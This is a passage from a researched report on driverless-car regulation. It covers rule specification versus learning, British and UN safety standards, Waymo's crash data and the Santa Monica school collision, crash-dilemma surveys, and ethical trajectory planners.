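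These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones are much stronger, so the scores may understate what current models can do. A model might also have been marked wrong because it ranked the rules differently from the researchers. When rules conflicted, the researchers applied a priority principle and cited Chinese law for it, although the questions covered five countries. The human scores suggest that most answers were still clear to drivers.

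Ma and colleagues found that training on the benchmark also improved route planning. For one model, it cut the average error over three seconds from 3.06 to 2.53 metres. That error is the distance from the path a human driver took, so the result shows that the model drove more like a person but not whether it was better at obeying the law.

### Does learning remove the need for a specification?

Elluswamy's argument is strongest where copying good drivers is enough. If a network trained on careful drivers handles puddles well, nobody needs to write a formula for them. Learning may also deal with some of the vague wording that logic could not settle, such as keeping right "as much as possible".

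The school bus law is different because it is meant to change what drivers do. Drivers in Austin still illegally pass school buses about 7,000 times a year, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what the law requires. The law also varies by state, so recordings from one state can show drivers lawfully doing something that is illegal in another. If a legislature changes the law, there will at first be no recordings of drivers obeying the new version, whereas engineers could change a written constraint overnight.

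Developers of learned drivers still make most of the choices a specification requires. They decide which recordings to discard, what to reward and which scenes count as a failed test. In the reward experiment, somebody had to choose the limit for an icy road and decide that beginning to slow counts as yielding. Learning reduces the number of rules engineers have to write, but it mainly moves rules like the school bus law into the choice of data, rewards and tests.

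Training leaves no written rule in the car for inspectors to read, so they have to measure how often the car obeys the law. To be 95% confident that a car passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, they would need about 3,000 representative encounters without a failure, and might have to repeat them after a major update. Someone would also have to decide whether one in 1,000 is low enough.

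## How safe is safe enough, and compared with whom

A car that passed one in 1,000 stopped school buses would break the law, which allows no passes, but might do far better than human drivers. Whether that is good enough depends on the standard. Regulators can require a car to obey every rule, require a fleet to crash less often than people do, or require a car to drive in each situation as a careful and competent driver would.

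A car can meet any one of these standards and fail another. In the first three rows of this table, the fleet has few crashes overall.

| What the car does | Obeys every rule | Fleet crashes less often than people | Drives as a careful and competent driver would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a crowded school gate at exactly the speed limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passes a stopped school bus because its sensors detect no children | No | Yes | No |
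| Crosses a solid line to leave room for a child who has fallen off a bicycle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drives carefully, in a fleet that works only on a city's most dangerous streets | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last row, every car drives well, but the fleet has more crashes per mile than the city's drivers because it operates on streets that are harder to drive. A crash rate also describes only a fleet over many miles, whereas an inspector can apply the other two standards to a single manoeuvre.

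### How the careful driver became the standard

British courts already judge people's driving against that of a careful and competent driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, anyone whose driving falls below what a court would expect of such a driver is guilty of careless driving, even if they have gone thirty years without a crash.

The Law Commissions consulted on three options for how safe a driverless car should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, so the Commissions left the choice to the government. Ministers later proposed the standard of a careful and competent driver, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles: Statement of Safety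 Principles Consultation* (2026).

The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024 according to the law firm CMS, combines elements of all three standards. A car passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel "safely and legally". Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer with the cars than without them.

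The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026. They require a self-driving car to:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
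9. operate only within its design limits
10. suit the territory where it drives.

The sixth and seventh affect how risk falls on different groups, a subject for the next part of this report.

The draft does not rank its ten principles. If a car can avoid a child only by crossing a solid line, the first principle requires it to stay in its lane and the third requires it to avoid the child. Ministers must have "particular regard" to all ten when they decide whether to authorise a car, so they can accept a breach of one for the sake of another.

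Under the tenth principle, a company that trains a car on human driving or compares it with human drivers should use data from sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers in comparable places. This would exclude recordings of the thousands of Austin drivers who pass school buses illegally each year.

People in the department's public workshops pointed out that "careful and competent" is still a vague phrase. They found it easier to describe such a driver's behaviour than the results it should produce, so the department based the draft on behaviour that examiners can test. Two British agencies have already adapted the assessment framework for human driving tests to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. Its definition of the careful and competent driver, as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, is demanding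 and much more exact.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government expects the full British framework to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), which summarises the letter.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that writes international vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless cars, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two regulations because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries, including Britain, that accept one another's vehicle approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is for a group that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

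According to the Department for Transport, the general standard in Regulation No. 185 is a level of safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". The rules also require the ADS to be free from unreasonable risk. The January 2026 draft of the Global Technical Regulation stated both requirements together, according to Connected Automated Driving.

The second requirement can cover dangers that a comparison with one driver would miss, such as many cars stopping at once during the San Francisco power failure.

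A manufacturer has to demonstrate all this in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For school buses, the claim might be that the car stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals. The evidence could include simulated stops, tests with real buses and records from the road. The argument would explain why that evidence is enough, for example by showing that the tests included low sun, hidden lamps and wrong answers from remote assistance. To make a good safety case, Waymo would have had to consider what would happen if its software mistook a loading bus for one trying to get past.

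According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, and monitor the cars after they go on sale. Each car must record safety data. Traffic rules remain national, so an approved car must still follow the rules of the country where it is driving.

The Department for Transport expected Regulation No. 185 to take effect in early 2027. That is more likely than Autonomous Vehicle International's report of about a month after adoption, because the treaty gives governments six months to object to a new regulation. The Global Technical Regulation has no single starting date, since each country has to bring it into its own law.

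### Why there is no target number

Some people who responded to the British government wanted a numerical standard, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as that of the safest tenth of drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this mainly because nobody could check it in time, since ministers have to authorise a car before it has driven far on British roads.

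Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on the American streets where it operates is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. To be 95% confident that a new driverless car did better, a company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash. A trial of 100 cars, each driving 35,000 miles a year, would take about four years to cover that distance. If the target were half the human rate, it would take eight years.

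The benchmark is also hard to set. Crash rates differ between types of road, and the department says problems with some police forces' records make local figures unreliable. Setting the target too high could keep out driverless cars that would have made the roads safer.

Critics think the careful and competent driver is too low a standard for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The department answers that the average driver is sometimes tired or drunk, so the standard is already higher than the average. It adds that no one has defined a standard above "careful and competent", and that inventing one would make Britain's rules inconsistent with the UN's.

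More seriously, outsiders cannot easily check whether ministers made the right decision. The department assumes that a car which behaves well in tests will have few crashes on the road, but tests can miss rare faults. A car that illegally drives past one in 1,000 stopped school buses has a 95% chance of making no mistake at 50 staged bus stops. The fault would probably appear only after authorisation, when a fleet of these cars encountered thousands of buses.

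Ministers therefore still need numbers once the cars are on the road. The Act requires them to report each year on how safely the self-driving fleet performs. They can't show that the cars have made roads safer without estimating how many crashes there would have been otherwise.

### What Waymo's crash figures show

Waymo publishes the largest such comparison. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. According to Waymo's safety data page, they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

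The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
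| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered the first 56.7 million miles and found similar reductions. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections.

Studies that use other measures have similar findings. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Insurance claims over 25.3 million miles were also lower, by 88% for property damage and 92% for injuries. New human-driven cars are a harder comparison than the average car because they have automatic braking and other aids, but Waymo's claims were still 86% and 90% lower than theirs, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous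 Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). These studies are not fully independent of Waymo, because they rely on its mileage or other data.

Most disputes concern the human side of the comparison. Drivers do not report every crash, while Waymo must report even minor ones. Waymo therefore assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles. Its own rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower. If the adjustment is too large, it overstates Waymo's advantage, but even without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would be 74% lower.

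A less obvious problem is that driverless taxis often travel empty, so a crash can hurt fewer people. In a single-author preprint, Jang looked at crashes that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. For driverless cars carrying passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap.

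Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is partly due to its cars carrying fewer people who could be hurt. But empty seats don't protect pedestrians, and pedestrian injury crashes fell by 93%. Airbag deployments, which depend much less on who is in the car, fell as much as injury crashes did.

Waymo's choice of roads also affects how its cars compare with human drivers. The company leaves freeways out of the human benchmark and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for conditions its cars have rarely driven in. In the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at UC Berkeley, says he thinks they are probably much safer than human drivers, but only where companies now let them operate. Other experts in the article noted the mild weather in those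 places and warned that companies have a reason to underreport crashes or classify them as less serious.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have about three in the distance Waymo has covered. The newspaper describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault.

All these comparisons use the average driver, while the new laws use a careful and competent one. Nobody has measured that driver's crash rate on the streets where Waymo operates. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the average driver's, so a careful driver would have to avoid more than 82% of the average driver's injury crashes to beat it. That would be difficult, because even perfect drivers get hit by others. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, a driver is as likely to be hit from behind as to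 hit the car in front. Waymo's fleet therefore probably matches careful drivers on average, at least on the streets it uses.

William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the newspaper that the best systems crash less often than people do, but that this can't yet be said of the industry as a whole. Waymo's average crash rate also doesn't show how its cars behave in every situation, because a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't raise the rate.

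### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off its passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left, now empty, onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth, went round the front of it and ran across the road through the gap just behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right, near the headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

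This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit the student, but 15 mph about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the company calculates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not given an impact speed.

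Waymo's estimate assumes a fair reaction time for the human driver. If the human driver and the car both brake at 6 m/s², the difference between 14 and 6 mph means the human starts braking about a third of a second after the car, which is quick for a person.

The comparison seems to assume, however, that the human driver was also doing 17 mph. A careful driver might have chosen a lower speed, and even a small difference would have mattered. When a car brakes at a steady rate over a given distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. Here that amount was

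17² − 6² = 253

A car will stop within that distance if it starts to brake at less than √253, or about 15.9 mph. The Waymo car would therefore have stopped short of the girl at 15 mph, the limit on the stretch of road it had just left. If it had been traveling at the 25 mph limit, it would have hit her at 19 mph or more, because √(25² − 253) is about 19.3.

A person who reacted a third of a second later than the car did would have had to drive even more slowly, at about 13 mph, to stop in time. So Waymo can be right that its car did better than an attentive driver would have at the same speed, even if a more careful driver would not have hit her, as its critics say.

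These calculations assume that the girl appeared at the same distance in front of the car, which might not have happened if it had been travelling more slowly. But she was crossing from the car's left and had almost reached its right-hand side, so if the car had arrived even a fraction of a second later, she might have got clear.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The car had just let its passenger out at the school. A driver who noticed all this would expect a child to step out between the vehicles, and so would have reason to slow down. Slowing from 17 to 13 mph for 100 metres would add about four seconds to the trip.

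Riggs defended the car by saying that Waymo's vehicles obey speed limits, while many people speed in school zones. He told KQED, in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. He is right about the danger of speed, but his defence compares the car with drivers who speed past schools, when it should be compared with a careful driver.

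Another dispute is whether the car broke the law. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it was probably speeding moments earlier, in the 15 mph zone. That doesn't follow from the published facts. If the car left that zone at 15 mph and started braking 8 metres later, a gentle acceleration of about 0.8 m/s² would have been enough to reach 17 mph. The car's recorded speeds would show whether it was speeding in the zone.

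On this evidence, the car may well have obeyed every rule, and its fleet had a good average safety record, but it probably did not drive as a careful and competent driver would have outside a school at that hour. It responded well after the collision, unlike the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped almost at once and moved to the kerb only after a remote assistance agent had called 911.

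Neither federal agency has reached a conclusion. The NTSB published its preliminary facts on 3 March 2026 and is still working on the probable cause. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", which is close to the careful driver test. News reports of 9 November, such as the one in The Straits Times, mentioned no outcome. NHTSA had asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, choose a speed there and recognise groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

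### Does a good average excuse a bad decision?

Koopman, the safety researcher, argues that it does not. He thinks a driverless car should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver does, and its manufacturer should answer for it when the car drives negligently. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still liable for leaving a swab inside the next one, and a company whose cars have prevented hundreds of injuries should likewise be liable if one of them drives too fast past a school and hits a child.

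If a good average safety record were an excuse, a company could also use it to avoid fixing known faults. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes. Suppose it knew that a software fault would injure one child a year. Its fleet would still be far safer than human drivers on average, so a standard based only on that average would give the company no reason to pay for a repair. A duty of care would require it to act once it knew about the fault.

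The main objection to strict rules is that they can lead to deaths too. The Department for Transport makes this argument against a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, which it expects would delay the cars and their benefits. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than average drivers would have had, or about three fewer per million miles. Its fleet was driving two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025. Taking it off the road for a week at that pace would mean about six more injury crashes, if Waymo's figures are right and average drivers made all the same journeys instead.

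That is a serious argument against taking a whole fleet off the road for a small fault, but a poor one against holding the company responsible for a collision or making it correct the software, because the cars can usually keep running in the meantime. If Waymo's taxis had passed the school at 13 mph, nobody would have had to wait longer for driverless taxis.

The two positions therefore conflict mainly when a fault is dangerous and the only quick remedy is to stop the cars. Austin's school district thought it faced such a case when it asked Waymo to stay off the roads before and after school. In such cases, a regulator has to compare the harm from the fault with the harm from replacing the cars with human drivers, and both estimates may be uncertain.

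Adding up injuries this way also treats them as interchangeable, no matter who is hurt. Waymo estimates that only about a fifth of the injury crashes its cars avoided would have hurt a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

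## Whose safety should count most

Some of a car's choices make one person safer and another less safe, so it matters whose injuries a fleet prevents as well as how many. The best-known example is an imagined crash in which a driverless car is going too fast to stop for ten pedestrians in the road ahead. It can either carry on and kill them or swerve into a wall and kill its only passenger.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that asked Americans about choices like this. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number of lives saved.

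People felt differently about cars they might own. In the third survey, respondents imagined riding with a family member and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths, although they still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral. In the fourth survey, respondents divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. Sacrificing one passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for their own.

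Most respondents wanted fewer deaths overall, but each had a reason to ride in a car that put its passengers first. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Average support for a law requiring every car to minimise deaths stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when one death would save ten people. The median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

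The researchers concluded that regulation might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule about sacrificing passengers would prevent five more. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would need 200 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay caused. These numbers are invented, but the argument gets stronger the rarer the crashes the rule applies to.

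The surveys are weaker evidence of what people would actually do. Respondents earned 25 cents each, did not represent the American population, and were judging a product that nobody could yet buy. Taxi passengers don't buy the car, but a taxi company competes for passengers and so has some of the same incentive to put their safety first.

### Forty million answers

Awad and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger study, *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car about to crash and chose which of two groups, made up of passengers or pedestrians, it should spare. The groups differed in features such as size, age, gender and social status, and some included animals. The site collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories.

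The main shared preferences were to spare more lives over fewer, younger people over older people, and humans over animals, according to the news release on Scimex. About 492,000 people also gave details such as their age, income, and political and religious views. MIT News reports that these details did not markedly affect their answers, and that geography mattered more.

The researchers sorted countries into three clusters. The western one included North America and much of Europe, the eastern one many countries in the Far East, and the southern one Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the eastern cluster and stronger in the southern one. Hölzer (2025) points out in *Enter Technico* that too few people in Africa took part for a distinct African cluster to emerge.

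The Moral Machine also made people choose which side to save. A smaller study by Bigman and Gray let them answer that the car should treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and the pattern was similar for other personal features, according to Hölzer's review of a 2025 book on crash dilemmas by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair.

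Researchers disagree about whether the preference for saving more lives also depends on forcing people to choose. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of people in the smaller study still wanted to save the larger group and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks they swapped the two figures. If he is right, the Moral Machine's best-supported finding is much less secure than it looks.

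### Objections to the dilemmas

Some critics object that such crashes hardly ever happen. Bonnefon and colleagues reply that with millions of cars, even very unlikely events will happen to some of them, and that the software will do something whether or not anyone has thought about it. Both points are true, but they don't show that the software needs a special rule for choosing victims. Hölzer argues that a car should brake by default instead of swerving, which would settle most of these cases without comparing the people involved.

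The dilemmas also assume that the car can predict exactly who will die. Suppose swerving into a wall gives a belted passenger a 10% chance of dying, while braking in the lane gives each of two pedestrians a 4% chance. Swerving leads to 0.10 expected deaths and braking to 0.08, so braking is better even though it endangers more people. If each pedestrian's chance is 6%, braking leads to 0.12 expected deaths and swerving is better. A car can't estimate such chances accurately enough to tell these two cases apart.

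Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios left out uncertainty. Paulo and Kirchmair defend this simplification, arguing that the many details of a realistic crash would obscure the moral question. Hölzer accepts this defence for philosophy but not for a book that makes recommendations to lawmakers. A law would have to specify how to weigh a likely broken leg against an unlikely death, and the simplified cases don't show how to do that.

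A third objection is that a majority can be wrong, so a survey of what people prefer cannot show that the preference is justified. Jean-François Bonnefon, who also worked on the Moral Machine, has said that the team included social status partly to show the limits of using such experiments to make policy.

Popular judgements can also be hard to turn into a consistent rule. In one study that Hölzer cites, about 90% of people thought it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but only about 10% would push a man off a bridge to stop it, even though both actions kill one person to save five. Paulo and Kirchmair imagine a version with cars where the only way to stop an empty car with failed brakes is to steer a small occupied car into its path. A program that only minimised deaths would do this, but most people would probably object.

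They favour using public opinion as one input. Their procedure first removes survey answers that reflect prejudice or a badly designed question, then compares the remaining results with established moral theories and revises each in light of the other. This is more defensible than a vote, but someone must still decide which answers count as prejudice.

### Age and the school bus

The preference for sparing the young conflicts with a rule that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published in 2017. When a crash is unavoidable, the rule forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age. It also forbids weighing victims against one another, although it allows general programming that reduces the number of people hurt.

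One argument for favouring the young is that they have more years of life to lose. Opponents reply that a person's claim to protection shouldn't shrink with age, and that a government which accepts age as a reason will find it harder to reject health or income. The rule would also be hard to apply, because current systems, according to Hölzer, cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes can't even count the people in front of them. A car programmed to spare the young would therefore sometimes kill a child to spare a short adult it had mistaken for one.

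The school bus rule exists mainly to protect children, but it does not make the forbidden distinction, because it applies before any crash has become unavoidable and it only delays other road users. If a car could avoid a child beside the bus only by hitting an old man on the pavement, the planner could not use the school bus rule to decide which of them to spare.

The rule also depends more on the situation than on age. It protects a parent who crosses in front of the bus as much as the children, but doesn't cover a child who crosses another street. A car that slows down near children is responding to the chance that they will run into the road, which doesn't require valuing their lives above other people's.

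However, the law does shift a little risk from students to drivers. Each stop for a bus slightly raises the chance of a rear-end crash. Legislators accepted that danger, without picking any particular victim, in exchange for a larger reduction in the danger to students.

### Sharing out small risks

Ordinary driving involves many choices of this kind. IEAI, the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics, explains that a car's choices about when to brake and how much distance to keep also determine who bears more risk.

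Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road. In position A, it stays well away from oncoming traffic and passes close to the cyclist. In position B, it gives the cyclist more room and moves closer to oncoming traffic. The numbers are invented and give the chance of serious injury per million passes.

| | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Highest individual risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
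| Position A | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Position B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Position A would lead to fewer serious injuries in total, six over a million passes against seven in position B. But position B divides the risk more equally and is better for whoever is worst off, since the highest risk is 4 instead of 5.

A supporter of position A can say that the fairer position, B, leads to one extra serious injury per million passes. A supporter of position B can reply that the passenger chose the trip and benefits from overtaking, while the cyclist gets nothing from it and has no metal shell for protection. If the cyclist's risk counts k times as much as the passenger's, the totals are 1 + 5k for A and 4 + 3k for B, so B has the lower total when k is above 1.5. The car could also stay behind the cyclist, which would probably be safer for both but slower.

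### A planner that weighs fairness

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned these ideas into software. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many trajectories and calculates the risk that each one creates for each road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories by validity. One that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if nothing better is available.
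3. It gives each trajectory in the best available group a cost, based on risk, progress and comfort. If no trajectory is fully valid, only risk counts.
4. It carries out the trajectory with the lowest cost for one time step, then starts again.

The maximum acceptable risk can rule out overtaking a cyclist, however much time overtaking would save. The researchers do not give a value for this maximum, because they think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

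The planner defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how much a collision changes a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × closing speed

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 30 mph hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 mph and the car's by less than 2 mph. The researchers used American crash records to estimate the harm from these changes in speed, with separate formulas for people inside and outside vehicles. They deliberately left out age and gender.

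The risk part of the cost combines four terms, in which each w is a weight:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- J_B is the average risk to all the road users the car has detected.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that the engineers choose.
- J_R gives less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger.

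In the cyclist example, the average-risk term J_B is 3 in position A and 3.5 in position B, while the equality term J_E is 4 in A and 1 in B. With equal weights on these two terms, the total is 7 for A and 4.5 for B. The planner picks the lower total, B, which gives the cyclist more room. It would pick A only if the weight on average risk were more than six times the weight on equality.

The third term, J_M, might not affect this choice. It depends on how bad a crash would be, not how likely it is, so if the greatest possible harm in both positions is a collision with the cyclist at the same speed, J_M is the same for both. Using J_M is therefore different from protecting the person with the highest risk, as in the table. Engineers also need the power in J_M to bring it down to the scale of the other terms. A harm of 0.3 would far outweigh risks of a few in a million, but raised to the tenth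 power it becomes about six in a million.

The equality term can lead a planner to choose a position that is riskier for everyone. Suppose position C gives the passenger and the cyclist a risk of 6 each. Its average risk is 6 and its difference is 0, so its cost is 6. Position A has a cost of 7, so a planner choosing between the two would pick C, although C is riskier for both people. Before comparing costs, engineers could prevent this by discarding any trajectory that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody.

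*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticises the planner. According to a later paper on motion planning, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the objection is that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. The cyclist example shows such a conflict. The weights settle it in practice, but they aren't a reason for one principle to give way to another.

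The responsibility term may be the hardest to defend. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. If someone breaks a traffic rule, the planner therefore reduces the weight of that person's risk in the average, though never to zero. It also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road.

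A child who runs into the road also breaks a rule. If the planner ignores age when it gives less weight to a rule-breaker's risk, as it does for harm, the child's risk will count for less than a law-abiding adult's, just when the child most needs protection. The researchers recognise that a careless pedestrian is different from one fleeing danger, and that the software may not be able to tell them apart. One safer choice would be to apply no reduction to anyone outside a vehicle.

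### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving each principle equal weight. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which considered only risks to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the others were close to zero.

The ethical and selfish planners created similar risks for the car's own occupants, but the ethical planner created much lower risks for other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. However, the crashes that occurred in the simulation did similar total harm to other road users under both planners. Because there were few crashes, neither result shows how many injuries the ethical planner would prevent. The researchers also left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated road users did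 not react to the car.

Li and Okhrin (2025) applied similar principles to a machine-learning driver in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. They trained it in simulation on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo cars and tested it on 75 others. During training, they limited the total risk the driver could create. The table shows average risks under the strictest limit.

| Version | Risk to its own car | Risk to others |
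|---|---|---|
| Trained without a risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the improvement for other people came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish version cut their risk by three quarters, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting others. The ethical version reduced their risk further, but only by a small amount compared with the variation between scenes.

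Li and Okhrin suggest that protecting others also protects the car's own occupants. Their results support this under the two stricter limits, but under the loosest limit the selfish version put its own car at less risk. A real conflict like the one between positions A and B may be uncommon in ordinary traffic.

In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The version trained without a penalty for risk tried to squeeze past, while the ethical version stayed behind. The test was easier than real driving, because the software predicted cyclists' and pedestrians' movements from their actual recorded paths, with some random error added, and the researchers assumed that the car detected everyone reliably.

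Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the same manoeuvre can look safe from one vehicle and dangerous from another. A car that pulls in from another driver's blind spot may have detected enough room, but the other driver doesn't know that. They argue that Geisslinger's planner doesn't account for differences in what people can predict or in how badly a crash would hurt them. The first criticism seems fair, but the second seems too harsh, since the formula for harm assigns a far larger change of speed to the cyclist than to the car.

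Their own planner estimates risk from each road user's point of view. They tested three versions of it in 683 simulated scenarios. One minimised the risk from its own car's point of view, another minimised the risk from other road users' point of view, and the third minimised the average of the two. Compared with the version that considered only its own car's view, the averaging version raised the risk for its own car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%.

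The version that considered only other people did worst overall. It put its own car in much more danger, yet didn't consistently make others safer than the balanced version did. A planner therefore doesn't need to sacrifice its passengers to treat other people better, at least in scenes like these. The scenes were T-junctions, merges and highway traffic, so they provide little evidence about pedestrians. The other vehicles also never reacted to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well other drivers could predict it.

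### People the car fails to detect

All these planners can share out risk only among the people they detect. If the car's software misses a child, even a planner with fair weights can drive as if the child weren't there.

Hölzer identifies three reasons why detection may work less well for some groups. Children are smaller, which makes them harder for sensors to detect. Training data may contain too few examples of a group. Engineers may also tune and test the software for overall performance, which can hide poor performance for a minority.

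A pedestrian's height can affect how early a driverless car detects them. At the same distance, a child 1.1 metres tall appears about 63% as tall in a camera image as a 1.75-metre adult. If the software detects people only once they reach a certain height in the image, and it first detects the adult at 80 metres, it will detect the child at about 50 metres. A driverless car braking moderately from 35 mph needs 49 metres to stop, so it would have about 31 metres to spare for the adult but only about 1 metre for the child.

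This illustrates a physical constraint, but a car with several cameras, lidar and radar may do much better. Measuring the real gap between children and adults requires separate results for each group. Suppose a system misses 2% of adults and 10% of children in a test where 5% of the pedestrians are children. Its overall miss rate is 2.4%, close to its rate for adults. Outside a school, where 80% of the pedestrians might be children, it would miss 8.4% of pedestrians.

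Engineers can't find out whether a car detects children less well unless they record which people in the test images are children. Recording this doesn't conflict with the German rule, because the purpose is to give children the same protection as everyone else. Hölzer thinks some unequal treatment will persist because of technical limits, so policymakers will have to decide how much of it to accept. They can also reduce the harm with rules that don't depend on detecting each person, such as the school bus rule.

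### The British draft

The British government's draft safety principles address these questions without mentioning crash dilemmas. According to the summary in the National Law Review, the sixth principle includes trying to minimise risk to a car's occupants and other road users, while avoiding any "disproportionate increase" in risk to any group. The seventh, on interacting safely with all road users, includes being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

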